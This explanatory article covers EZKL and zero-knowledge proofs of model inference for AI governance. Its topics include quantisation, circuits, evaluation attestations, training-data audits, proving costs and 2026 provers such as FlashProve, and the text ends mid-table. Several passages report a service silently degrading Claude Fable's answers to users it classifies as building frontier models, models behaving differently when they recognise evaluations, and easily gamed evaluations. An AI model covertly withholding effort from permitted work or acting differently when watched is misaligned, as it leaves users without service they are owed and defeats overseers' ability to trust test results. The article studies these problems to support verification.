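# EZKL and zero-knowledge proofs in AI governance and compute verification

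## How EZKL proves that a model produced an output

EZKL is a software library for generating cryptographic proofs that a machine-learning model computed a particular output. The proofs can keep the model, the input or both secret. The company Zkonduit develops the library and at first aimed it mainly at blockchain applications. Researchers, AI companies and policy groups have since proposed using such proofs in AI governance, where they might help outsiders check which model a company is serving, audit a model its owner keeps private, or verify compliance with rules on the use of computing power.

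When someone queries a model over the internet, the output doesn't show which weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) produced it. *ZKML* (Cho, 2025) describes Alice, who has spent heavily on a proprietary model, and her client Bob, who wants to know that he is getting GPT-4 and not GPT-3. Alice could prove this by handing over the weights, but that would give away her product. A regulator that has tested one model has the same problem as Bob when it sees outputs from a company's servers, because it can't tell from the outputs whether the model it tested produced them.

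In Cho's solution, Alice first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that ties her to one set of weights without disclosing them. With each output, she then sends Bob a proof that the committed weights produced it. Alice is the prover and Bob is the verifier. The model is a function f with weights w, input x and output y. The commitment is h = H(w), where H is a hash function for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same result. Bob sees h, x and y, and Alice proves that she knows some w for which H(w) = h and f(w, x) = y.

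Bob needs the proof to be sound, meaning that a prover with any realistic amount of computing power has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement past him. Alice needs it to be zero-knowledge, so that Bob learns that the statement is true and nothing more about w. Cryptographers make this precise by asking whether someone without w could generate fake proofs that Bob could not tell from real ones. If so, the real ones cannot be leaking anything about w. (The faker in this thought experiment gets an advantage that no real prover has, such as a secret number from the system's setup. Otherwise the fakes would break soundness.)

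The zero-knowledge property covers only the proof. Bob still sees the outputs, and enough of them can reveal a lot. EZKL's *Security* warns of membership inference attacks, which try to determine whether a given record was in a model's training data.

EZKL's proofs are zkSNARKs, which are zero-knowledge proofs that are short, quick to check and require no back-and-forth between the parties. EZKL uses the Halo2 proof system, created by the cryptocurrency project Zcash. Zcash defines a short, or "succinct", proof as one whose length is polylogarithmic in the size of the computation, so doubling the computation barely lengthens the proof. Using such proofs for machine learning is called zkML.

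### The project and its current state

*Honey I SNARKED the GPT*, by Gănescu and Morton, dates the start of the project to August 2022. Jason Morton, the company's co-founder and chief executive, was previously a mathematics professor studying applied algebraic geometry, according to his Devcon conference profile, *Jason Morton*. The company also goes by EZKL, and PL Network's directory entry, *EZKL*, lists it as a seed-stage business whose mission is to create standards in AI safety.

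Zkonduit released fifteen versions of the library in 2025, according to piwheels' *ezkl*, and one in 2026, version 23.0.5 on 20 February. PyPI's *ezkl* (2026), the library's page in the main index of Python packages, lists nothing newer. Release counts are a crude measure of activity, since developers can change code between releases. Outside researchers still work with the library. *A Separation Principle for Lookup-Based zkML* (Jo, 2026), published in July, reports measurements of it.

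EZKL's licence terms are less clear than the term "open software" suggests. Safety CLI's *Ezkl* lists version 15.5.0, from November 2024, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. EZKL's *Products* allows anyone to install and run the library locally for free, but requires commercial users to have a licence past a certain version. Zkonduit left that version number as a placeholder, "version X.X.X", so a company that wanted to build on EZKL would have to ask which versions require a licence.

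Zkonduit also runs Lilith, a computing cluster that generates proofs remotely, because large models often need more computing resources than a developer's own machine has. Users upload the model and the input, which gives Zkonduit the information the proof is supposed to hide. An owner who wants to keep the weights from Zkonduit would have to generate proofs on its own hardware or arrange a private deployment.

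### From a trained model to a circuit

The pipeline begins with a trained model from an ordinary framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow. The developer exports it to ONNX, a standard file format that describes a model as a graph of operations. ONNX has over 100 operations, and EZKL's developers at first wrote a cryptographic equivalent for each by hand. Gănescu and Morton recount that the developers then discovered tract, a library that reduces an ONNX graph to combinations of about 20 operations. Matrix multiplication, dot products and many other linear operations become one operation, Einstein summation, which is a general way to multiply and add up the entries of arrays.

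The developer then chooses a numerical scale. Halo2 works in a finite field, here the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for a very large prime p, with arithmetic that wraps around at p. The field has no decimals, so EZKL quantises the model by multiplying each decimal number by the scale (by default a power of two) and rounding to an integer. A negative number such as −64 becomes p − 64. The developer can set the scale by hand or run a calibration command, which EZKL's *Setup* describes as tuning the settings either for accuracy or for lower resource use.

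Take a single neuron with weights 0.75 and −0.5, inputs 0.5 and 0.25, and a scale of 128. The weights become 96 and −64, and the inputs become 64 and 32. In integers the neuron computes

96 × 64 + (−64) × 32 = 6,144 − 2,048 = 4,096.

The weights and inputs were each multiplied by 128, so the result is in units of 1/16,384 (128 × 128). Dividing 4,096 by 16,384 gives 0.25, the same as with the original decimals.

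EZKL compiles the quantised model into a circuit, which is the same computation rewritten as arithmetic constraints. A Halo2 circuit is a large table of numbers whose rows must satisfy given equations. For a dot product, the equation is weight × input + previous total = new total. The example fills two rows.

| Weight | Input | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 64 | 6,144 |
| −64 | 32 | 4,096 |

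To report 5,000, a prover would have to write a number that breaks one of the equations. Real circuits are much longer. Gănescu and Morton needed about 16 million constraints for a toy language model with 250,000 parameters.

The arithmetic was exact only because all four decimals are multiples of 1/128. A weight of 0.3 becomes 38.4 when multiplied by 128, which rounds to 38, or 0.296875 after dividing by 128. If the 0.75 weight were 0.3 instead, this rounding would lower the neuron's output from 0.025 to about 0.0234, so a 1% error in one weight would cause a 6% error in the result. In a credit model with a cut-off at 0.024, the original would accept an applicant whom the quantised version rejects.

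The proof therefore concerns the quantised model, not the original. Zkonduit's *EZKL*, the project's README, notes that outputs in Python and in EZKL may differ slightly. The difference will usually be harmless, but an auditor who tests the original model and then accepts proofs about the quantised one is assuming, without proof, that the two are equivalent. The auditor can easily avoid this by testing the quantised model instead.

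Additions and multiplications can express the linear parts of a network, but the non-linear parts are harder. The common ReLU function, for example, leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. In a finite field, −64 is represented as p − 64, which is another large number, and testing whether it "is negative" using only additions and multiplications takes many extra constraints. EZKL uses lookup tables instead. At setup it lists all the permitted input-output pairs, such as (−64, 0) and (32, 32), and the prover later shows that every pair in its computation appears in that list. EZKL handles exponentials, which transformers need for their attention layers, the same way.

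A lookup table covers a limited range, and scales grow with every multiplication. If the ReLU table in the example ran from −128 to 127, 4,096 would fall outside it, and another layer of weights would raise the scale from 16,384 to over two million. So EZKL periodically "divides down", using a lookup to do the division. In the example, dividing 4,096 by 128 gives 32, which represents 0.25 at the original scale and fits in the table.

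A finer scale would shrink the rounding error. At a scale of 16,384, the weight 0.3 becomes 4,915, which represents 0.29999. But finer precision needs bigger tables, which make proving slower. In *Towards Quantization-Native Zero-Knowledge Verification for INT4 Large Language Model Inference*, Akor, Ahakonye and colleagues timed EZKL on one very small network layer (8 inputs, 16 hidden units, 8 outputs) at three precision settings. Proving took 0.90 seconds with a table of 128 entries, 1.98 seconds with 1,024 and 20.19 seconds with 16,384. These results call for some caution because the researchers were promoting a rival design, but they also reported that their design took 3.44 seconds, slower than EZKL at its coarsest setting.

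### Keys, witness and proof

Once the circuit exists, the developer generates a proving key for making proofs and a verification key for checking them. Both keys work only for that circuit, so any change to it requires a new pair. Generating the keys also requires a structured reference string, a public file of numbers computed from a secret that nobody should know, because anyone who knew it could forge proofs. *Demystifying ZKML*, a tutorial by Vid Kersic, traces the string that EZKL downloads to a "powers of tau" ceremony hosted by a research group at the Ethereum Foundation. In such a ceremony, many people each mix in their own randomness and then delete it, and nobody can recover the secret as long as at least one of them really deleted theirs.

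For each inference, the prover runs the quantised model on the actual input and records a witness, which EZKL's *Prove* defines as the input, all the intermediate layer outputs, the final output and any other data the proof needs. The witness is the filled-in table from the example. Sending it to the verifier would be convincing, but it would reveal all of this data, and checking it row by row would take at least as much work as running the model.

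Halo2 solves both problems with polynomials. The prover encodes each column of the table as a polynomial and commits to it. All the row equations hold exactly when a certain identity between these polynomials holds, and the verifier can test that identity at a single random point. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree on at most d points, while the field has roughly 2²⁵⁴ elements, so even with d in the billions a false identity has practically no chance of passing. The prover derives the random point by hashing its commitments, so the two parties don't need to interact. The prover also fills spare rows with random values so that the opened values reveal nothing about the real ones.

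The verifier checks the proof with the verification key, on a command line, in a browser or in a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain. In tests by Akor and colleagues, EZKL's proofs were about 19 kilobytes and took 15 to 162 milliseconds to check.

Zkonduit's *EZKL makes zero-knowledge easier* reports that EZKL can prove an "MNIST-sized" inference, meaning one by a network that reads 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, in under a second with less than 180 MB of memory. Zkonduit does not specify the hardware or the date of these figures. Frontier language models are millions of times larger, and the main objection to zkML is based on this difference in size.

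### Choosing what to hide

Zkonduit lists three statements that a user can prove:

- "I ran this publicly available neural network on some private data", with the stated output.
- The user ran a private network on public data and got the stated output.
- The user correctly ran a public network on public data and got the stated output.

EZKL's documentation gives examples in which the data is private, the model is private, or both are public. A medical researcher can prove a disease-detection model's benchmark results without showing reviewers the patients' records. A hedge fund can prove how its proprietary model performs on data that an investor supplies. When the model and data are both public, the proof only saves computation. For example, a blockchain that lacks the computing power to run a portfolio model can still check a short proof that someone else ran it.

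The developer sets the visibility of the input, the weights and the output separately, before generating the keys. By default, the output is public and the other two are private. EZKL's *Visibility* explains that a prover can freely choose whatever is private, so a proof made with the default settings gives the verifier almost no information about which model ran. The documentation uses the example of a model with one weight, c, that computes z = cx + y. If the verifier sees only that z is 10, the prover might have used c = 3, x = 2 and y = 4, or might have set c and x to zero and y to 10. The proof is valid in both cases.

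To show which model produced an output, the developer has to tie the proof to specific weights. "Fixed" weights go into the circuit at setup, so the verification key acts as a commitment to them, and new weights require a new verifier. "Hashed" weights stay outside the circuit, and each proof carries their hash. This makes it easy to switch models by asking for a different hash, but proving is somewhat slower. The developer can also replace the hash with a KZG commitment, the kind Halo2 uses for its polynomials.

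The hash h helps only if the verifier already has it from another source. An auditor who recorded h while testing the model can check later proofs against it. If the verifier first sees h in the proof, they learn only that some set of weights produced this output.

An EZKL proof also doesn't show that the input is authentic. It can prove that a certain model labels an image as a cat, but the image might be fabricated. The documentation suggests having a trusted source, such as a camera, sign a hash of the image, and including the same hash in the proof. The verifier then checks both the signature and the proof, but neither shows that the camera can be trusted.

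### Bugs and audits

All of this assumes that the circuit contains every constraint it should. If the compiler left out the equation for the second row in the example above, a prover could write any total and the proof would still pass. Cryptographers call such a circuit under-constrained. The developers argue in EZKL's security notes that a compiler should eventually be less prone to these mistakes than people writing circuits by hand. That is plausible, but a mistake in the compiler can affect every model it compiles. The underlying proof system can also fail. In July 2025, the security firm zkSecurity described a bug in Halo2 in which a single extra query broke soundness. EZKL uses its own modified version of Halo2, so the bug may not have affected it.

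The security company Trail of Bits reviewed the cryptography in EZKL version 21.0.0 in March 2025. The review took eleven weeks of effort, according to the company's report, *Zkonduit EZKL* (2025). Zkonduit has since released version 23.0.5, and its README lists no later audit.

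## The case for proving model identity and auditing models in private

Supporters of zkML begin their case with the risk of model substitution, where a provider serves a different model from the one it promised or a regulator approved. Providers have a commercial incentive to do this because smaller models are cheaper to run and safety training can make a model worse at the tasks customers pay for. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) compares the danger to Volkswagen's cheating in emissions tests. A vendor could fine-tune a model to be safe and unbiased, publish the test results, and then serve the version without the fine-tuning because it performs better. Camuto and another co-author, Jason Morton, work for Zkonduit, which would profit if regulators adopted zkML proofs as a safety standard.

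The paper also points to models with no public interface, such as CV screeners and tools that police forces use internally. Outsiders can't test these at all, so they have to accept whatever figures the owner publishes.

The AI company Anthropic made a similar argument in November 2026, when it released FlashProve, its own prototype for proving which model wrote a reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes how a routing service could secretly replace the model a customer paid for to save money, or an attacker could alter the text in transit. Anthropic adds that proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. Pogorelec (2026) notes in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that outside evaluators have the same problem. Tang (2026) adds in *Safety Cases We Can Check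 Together* that outsiders can't confirm that a published test transcript is complete.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in 2026 several organisations could not fully evaluate Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, because the service refused some test prompts and routed others to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. On one test, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%, so a score would have at least partly measured Opus. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* discusses a related policy in Fable's system card, the document Anthropic published about the model at release. If a classifier detected that someone was using Fable to develop frontier language models, the service would silently degrade Fable's behaviour. Anthropic disclosed the policy, but a user who got a poor answer couldn't tell whether the policy was the reason. Forethought concludes that companies should take guarantees about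 what happens when a model runs as seriously as their published specifications of how it should behave.

### Proving a test score

South and colleagues used EZKL to produce evaluation attestations, which are proofs that a committed model obtained a stated result on a stated test. The procedure has four steps:

1. The provider compiles the model into a circuit and publishes h, the hash of its weights.
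2. The provider runs the model on the test items in the ordinary way and saves a witness for each.
3. For each item, the provider proves that weights with the hash h turn that input into that output.
4. The provider combines these proofs into a score.

For N test items with inputs xᵢ and correct answers yᵢ, the final claim is that the prover knows weights w for which H(w) = h and the average error (1/N) Σ |yᵢ − f(w, xᵢ)| equals the published value.

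How the provider combines the proofs affects what outsiders can find out. The simplest way is to publish them all in a bundle. Anyone can then check each proof, compare the outputs with the correct answers and calculate the score. They can also calculate things the provider didn't intend to report. For example, someone with all the outputs could discover that a face-recognition system with good overall accuracy works much better on white and male faces. The provider may dislike the bundle for that reason, or because a competitor could train a copycat model on the outputs.

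Alternatively, the provider can write another circuit that checks all the proofs, computes the score and reveals only that score. This protects the outputs, but it also hides the difference between groups unless the auditor asked for it in advance. Someone also has to audit the scoring code. A language model that writes programs is even harder to score in private, because the extra circuit would have to run each program and check its result.

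South and colleagues timed EZKL on eight small models. Six of them show the range:

| Model | Parameters | Proving one inference | Verifying it | Proving key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 30 | 0.1 s | 0.01 s | 715 KB |
| Simple neural network | 3,600 | 0.3 s | 0.02 s | 14 MB |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 0.03 s | 390 MB |
| LSTM (an older type of sequence model) | 29,000 | 35 s | 0.10 s | 4.1 GB |
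| Image generator (decoder only) | 1,065,000 | 142 s | 0.42 s | 16 GB |
| nanoGPT (a toy language model) | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 2.69 s | 219 GB |

The language model, nanoGPT, took far longer to prove than the image generator despite having a quarter of the parameters, because proving time depends on the number of operations and nanoGPT performs about four times as many. It also needs a new proof for every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. A test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions with one-token answers would have taken 32 days on one machine. The provider could spread the proofs over many machines, but each would need enough memory for the 219 GB proving key, which South and colleagues found to be the tightest limit.

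These timings are now mainly of historical interest, since Anthropic's prototype works on a model with 400 billion parameters. The four steps don't depend on EZKL's speed and could also work with a faster proof system.

### Tying later outputs to the tested model

The attestation alone shows only that a model with this score exists. To learn whether they are getting that model, customers need a proof about their own queries that contains the same h. Waiting 46 minutes for each token would make the service useless, so South and colleagues propose "predict, then prove". The provider answers at once, saves the witness, and produces the proof later, either for every query or only for those that a customer challenges.

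A fairly small number of random challenges can catch a provider that substitutes another model. Suppose the provider does this for one request in 100, and the substitute's answers differ from the real model's. With 300 random challenges, the chance of catching at least one substitution is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If the provider substitutes half the time, five challenges give a 97% chance. The provider must not be able to predict which requests customers will challenge, or it can use the real model for only those requests.

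Someone has to pay for the challenges. South and colleagues suggest rewarding customers when the provider fails their challenge. The reward would have to be large when cheating is rare. If providers fail one challenge in 100, customers break even only when the reward is 100 times the cost of a proof.

A late proof is also slightly weaker than an immediate one. It shows that the committed model can produce this output from this input, but not that it did so at the time. If the provider had used a cheaper model that happened to give the same answer, it would still pass the challenge. This will happen often with models that only answer yes or no, although the customer still gets the answer that the tested model would have given. Two models are less likely to produce the same long text, but language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the provider would have to commit to its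 random choices in advance. Otherwise it could pass off the cheaper model's answer as an unlikely output of the committed model.

### Auditing the training data

Some questions are about how a company made a model, such as whether it trained on a photographer's pictures. The company may not want to show the photographer its data. For such cases, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) designed a protocol called ZKAudit in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*. The company publishes commitments to its dataset and final weights, and proves that training on this dataset produced these weights. An auditor then sends a function to compute on the hidden data and weights, and the company returns the result with a proof that it ran the function correctly.

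Proving the training is the expensive part. Training consists of many small corrections to the weights. For MobileNet v2, a standard image classifier, proving one correction from a single image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision, and verifying it took about 10 milliseconds. The researchers ran the full training in the restricted arithmetic that the proofs require and estimated what all the proofs would cost. The restricted arithmetic reduced accuracy by only 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points on three image datasets.

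They priced several audits on small datasets:

- **Copyright:** checking that none of 1,020 training images resembled a rightsholder's image cost $108.
- **Censorship:** checking whether a film recommender had pushed an item down its rankings cost $0.42 for an estimate within five percentage points, and $10.59 for one within a single point. The sharper estimate needed 25 times as many samples.
- **Counterfactual:** training the recommender a second time with something changed, to see how its recommendations differed, cost $8,456.

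Waiwitlikhit and colleagues note that $8,456 is 0.07% of the average cost of a financial audit at a company in the S&P 500. The comparison is too generous, since their recommender covered 6,040 users and 3,706 films, and a large company's would be much larger. Still, the experiments show that a company can answer a precise question about its training data without revealing the data to anyone.

An audit proves only the exact claim it checks, though. In the copyright audit, software reduces each image to a list of features, and the proof shows that no list is too similar to the rightsholder's. If a crop or a filter changes the features enough, a copied image will pass. The protocol also allows training to start from a public model trained by someone else. The proof then covers only the later training, so the rightsholder's images could have been used in the earlier training. ZKAudit also doesn't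 protect against data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the dataset. If the company followed the protocol and trained on those examples, the proof would still be valid.

A company would also need software to organise all this. In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) built a framework, ZKMLOps, that stores the committed models and data, runs a chosen proof system and tracks each audit. They tested it with EZKL and a second proof system, snarkjs, on models for tabular data and on versions of MobileNet v2 of increasing size. The framework added a stable amount of time to each audit, which became negligible as the proofs took longer. They also compared full zero-knowledge proofs with lighter methods and concluded that full proofs suit on-demand audits, in which an auditor asks about a particular decision. In their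 example, an auditor of a financial risk model might ask whether the approved model produced a certain result from approved data.

### From "proved" to "safe"

Scaramuzza and colleagues describe these proofs as evidence an auditor can use to judge whether a company complies with the law. The auditor still has to draw a conclusion from the evidence, and in a simple case can calculate how strongly the evidence supports that conclusion.

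Suppose an auditor draws 1,000 customer prompts at random, and a company proves that its committed model gave no harmful answer to any of them. If the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.003. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. A service that receives ten million such prompts a day could still give up to about 30,000 harmful answers in that time.

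The calculation is valid only if the auditor draws the prompts after the company has committed to the weights. A company that knew the prompts beforehand could train the model on them, and one that drew its own samples could keep drawing until the model passed, then publish only that proof. A model with a failure rate of 0.3% has a 5% chance of passing each time, so it has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts.

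Someone also has to decide which answers count as harmful. If the auditor uses an automatic grader that misses half the harmful answers, the same clean result only puts the true rate below about 0.6%. A proof that the grader ran correctly would not reveal that it misses those answers.

Most importantly, the 0.3% applies only to the kind of prompts that the auditor sampled, not to prompts chosen by an attacker. A model that fails on one customer prompt in 10,000 has a 90% chance of passing the test, but an attacker who finds a prompt that makes it fail can use that prompt every time. Attackers can also write prompts unlike anything customers send, which a random sample would never include. An auditor could commission a team of attackers and have the company prove the model's answers to their prompts. The result would cover only the attacks that the team thought of, and the auditor could not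 use it to estimate how often other attacks would succeed.

South and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They warn that a provider could train a bad model to do well on a particular set of tests and then serve that same model, which would pass every check. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) argues more generally that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it, and adds that researchers have repeatedly found AI evaluations easy to game.

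Even a well-chosen test may not predict how a model behaves in use, because models often recognise tests. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety evaluations with their behaviour in similar real situations. The evaluations examined how AI agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in the evaluations than in real use. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose shifted its results substantially, in one direction when the description was correct and in the other when it was incorrect. A proven score from these evaluations would have made the models look less safe than they were, but the error could go the other way in other tests.

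The model is also only one part of the service. *the name is not the model*, an online post, lists other parts that affect what a user sees, including the developer's instructions, safety filters, tools and routing between providers. Its author found that a safety result for one model name did not hold when requests went through a different route, but stresses that the weights may have been the same on both routes. If so, a proof of the weights would have passed on both, even though only one matched the safety result.

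A provider could extend the proof to some of these parts. If the provider publishes the input or its hash, a verifier who knows the full approved input could detect an added instruction. If the input stays private, the provider could tell the approved model to give worse answers and still produce a valid proof. For policies like the one in Fable's system card, a proof would therefore expose a switch to other weights but might not expose a hidden instruction. A safety filter is usually another model, so the provider could also commit to the filter and prove its outputs, though this would take more computation. Tools are harder to cover because a proof can't authenticate the results of a web search.

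### Binding an audit to the deployed model

Supporters can accept all these limits and still argue that proofs add something audits lack. An ordinary audit report describes the model the auditor saw. The company can later replace the model and keep the name, and readers of the report won't know. An attestation ties the audit result to h, and the company can't produce a valid proof for h with different weights. This doesn't improve a poor audit, but customers at least know that the result applies to the model they are using. In the Volkswagen-style case, the vendor would have to serve the fine-tuned model or fail its challenges.

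This is a good argument, but any retraining changes h, so even after a harmless update the audit no longer covers the deployed model. Companies update models often, and a regulator would have to decide which updates need a new test. Yet a company could remove a safety filter without changing h.

Special hardware can also link a test result to a specific model. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes "attestable audits", in which the auditor runs the test inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that signs a statement of what code it ran. Outsiders can check which model was tested and under which conditions without trusting the auditor's staff or computers. But they have to trust the chip's maker, which a zero-knowledge proof doesn't require.

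The value of these methods depends on what outside evaluators can already see, which changed during 2026. Until recently, evaluators often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this access is too limited and comes too late. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release, and many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Apollo, which evaluates AI models, wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. According to Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), frontier AI companies committed in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators such access to training, evaluation and deployment.

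An evaluator with that access can read the hidden instructions, inspect the filters and ask staff why they changed something, none of which a zero-knowledge proof allows. But the public still has to trust the evaluator's findings, and *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026) cautions that access doesn't by itself make the results useful. An attestation would let outsiders check the reported score without trusting the evaluator, although they would still depend on its choice of test.

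An embedded evaluator could also publish h, so customers could check later outputs against it. Inside the company there are no customers to issue challenges, so the evaluator would have to.

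## The objection that proofs cost too much for frontier models

Making a proof takes far more computing than running the model. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) report that proving an inference usually takes at least 1,000 times as long as running it. A provider that serves its customers with 1,000 GPUs would then need at least a million more to prove every reply. Anchuri and colleagues think a slow proof might be tolerable for training, which happens rarely. But providers run inferences constantly, and each one takes little computing, so they need proofs that add almost none.

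*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews twenty mechanisms for governing AI models in use and rates how close each is to deployment. Commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them. Zero-knowledge proofs of inference receive the third of four ratings, "requires R&D", meaning that key components are missing and may take five to ten years to develop. None of the four vendors in the review (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon) offered such proofs. The paper rates trusted execution environments as two to three years away, so a regulator who wants to check model identity soon has reason to consider them first.

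The ratings are mostly one researcher's judgement, although a second rater agreed on five of the seven mechanisms they re-rated. The ratings also rely on vendor documents from May 2026, before two companies published figures for much faster provers.

### Where the cost comes from

Proofs require so much computation partly because of the arithmetic they use. Chip makers design GPUs to multiply short numbers quickly, often only 4 or 8 bits long. The numbers in EZKL's finite field are about 254 bits long. A GPU that handles 32 bits at a time has to split each one into eight pieces, so one multiplication becomes 64, plus the work of reducing the result modulo the field's prime, p. Some newer systems avoid most of this work by using a much smaller field.

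Matrix multiplications make up most of the computation in running a language model, but proving them takes fairly little computation. To check that matrices A and B multiply to C, a verifier can pick a random vector r and compare A(Br) with Cr. If C is wrong, the results will almost never match. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, this check takes about 50 million multiplications, while recomputing C the standard way takes 69 billion. Many fast zkML systems use a method called sumcheck, which uses randomness in a similar way.

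Non-linear functions have no comparable shortcut, and the prover usually has to handle their values one by one with lookup tables. The slowest to prove is softmax, which attention layers use to set how strongly each token influences the others. Each attention head applies softmax to a grid with one entry for every pair of tokens. In OPT-1.3B, a small language model with 32 heads per layer, a 512-token text produces 32 × 512 × 512 entries, or about 8.4 million, in every layer. Doubling the length of the text quadruples that number. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a paper on proving training, reports that softmax took 56–64% of the proving time at 512 tokens on four models with one to two billion parameters.

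The prover also needs a lot of memory, because it has to work with the intermediate values of the whole computation. DeepProve is a system designed to prove language-model inference from end to end (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, *DeepProve*, 2026). *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that DeepProve took 509 seconds to prove 256 tokens for a model with 270 million parameters. It used up to 66 GB of GPU memory and 95 GB of ordinary memory, though the weights of a model that size fit in about half a gigabyte.

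The overhead was already falling before 2026. zkLLM, a research system from 2024, could prove a 2,048-token inference by a 13-billion-parameter model in about 13 minutes, or 0.4 seconds per token, on one A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* also reports new measurements of zkLLM on a 7-billion-parameter model. Proving took 33.6 seconds for 1,024 tokens (341 times as long as running the model) and 47.8 seconds for 2,048 tokens (249 times as long). The ratio fell because doubling the text length doubled the running time but added only 42% to the proving time. Even this older system can therefore do better than the 1,000-fold overhead in the objection, at least if the one-off setup is excluded, as it is in these measurements.

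### FlashProve

Anthropic built FlashProve with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, or "experts", so only about 17 billion parameters are active for any one token.

The provider first commits to the weights. According to Pogorelec, this takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. Customers download one 6.5 MB file per commitment. The provider then answers requests as usual and generates the proofs afterwards.

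Three design choices account for much of the speed, as Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, explains:

- **Proving after the reply.** A language model has to write its reply one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. Once the reply exists, the prover can process all the tokens together, and it can put several requests in one batch.
- **Skipping inactive experts.** The work for each request grows with the 17 billion active parameters, not with all 400 billion.
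- **Streaming the weights.** The prover loads the weights from ordinary memory in pieces the size of a layer. It therefore needs only one GPU with 80 GB of memory, plus about 290 GB of ordinary memory, even though the whole model would not fit on the GPU.

FlashProve proved a batch of 24 requests in about 221 to 226 seconds using 24 CPU cores and one H100, a GPU that data centres commonly use for AI. At the maximum of 1,024 tokens per request, this is about 110 tokens a second. A single request ran at only 17 tokens a second, so one of maximum length would take about a minute. Larger batches were slightly faster but unreliable on an 80 GB card.

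The proof for one 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB, about a thousand times the size of the EZKL proofs that Akor and colleagues measured, and it covers a few kilobytes of text. Checking it takes 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads, or 21 seconds on one. That size and delay would be awkward for a chat app on a phone, but an auditor could easily handle them.

Anthropic measured the overhead by comparing FlashProve with vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, running Maverick on eight H100s. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load Anthropic tested. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports only one previous proof for Maverick, which took 14.3 hours to cover 1,000 tokens. FlashProve takes nine seconds to cover 1,000 tokens at its batch rate.

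### How far to trust the prover and its code

Anthropic's model Claude helped build FlashProve. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's choices can be hard to audit, so the team wrote the main security guarantees in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. They proved that the protocol is sound and zero-knowledge, and that honest proofs pass verification.

The release includes a fast C++ verifier for everyday use and a slow one written in Lean. Anthropic has proved that the Lean verifier accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The two agreed on every test proof, which is good evidence that the C++ verifier works, although tests can't rule out a rare input on which they differ.

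Pogorelec also notes that Anthropic doesn't promise that the FlashProve paper, the Lean version of the protocol and the running code match. Someone has to read the Lean statements and confirm that they describe the intended protocol. No part of the prover is formally verified. A bug in the prover shouldn't let a false statement through, because the verifier would reject it, but the bug could leak information about the weights. The provider therefore has more reason than its customers to audit the prover.

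Anthropic measured FlashProve on a 4-bit version of Maverick, while the vLLM comparison used an 8-bit version. As with EZKL's quantised models, a proof about one version doesn't cover the other. Anthropic calls the release "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda", so the release doesn't contradict Ansari's finding that no vendor offers zkML as a product.

The cap of 1,024 tokens per request matters more. An AI agent working on a large software project may read a hundred thousand tokens before it replies. With 100 times as many tokens, most of the work grows 100-fold, but the work for full attention grows 10,000-fold. Attention grows this way in ordinary inference too, but proving softmax takes an unusual amount of computation, so the overhead would probably rise. *Sable* (2026), which presents another fast prover, notes that attention is only a small part of the work at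 FlashProve's length.

### Other provers in 2026

The startup Attestable announced in August 2026 that it could produce proofs for longer texts. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, by the IT firm noze, compares the company's launch post with its technical blog. In the launch post, Attestable says people had considered practical zero-knowledge proofs for AI impossible, and claims "We solved it." The blog is more modest, giving "alpha results" for Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, on one H100. The system processed 53 tokens a second on a single text of 16,000 tokens, the longest it supports. The proofs are 4 to 8 MB and take less than a second to check.

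According to noze, Attestable had not named its proof system, published a security analysis or released anything that would let outsiders repeat the measurements by 12 August. The speed is plausible, because other systems have similar proving times per parameter per token, which the table gives in picoseconds (trillionths of a second). The figures for zkLLM, Sable and FlashProve come from the *Sable* paper, and Attestable's is calculated from its 53 tokens a second and 31 billion parameters.

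| System | Model | GPU | Time per parameter and token |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | A100 | 30.2 ps |
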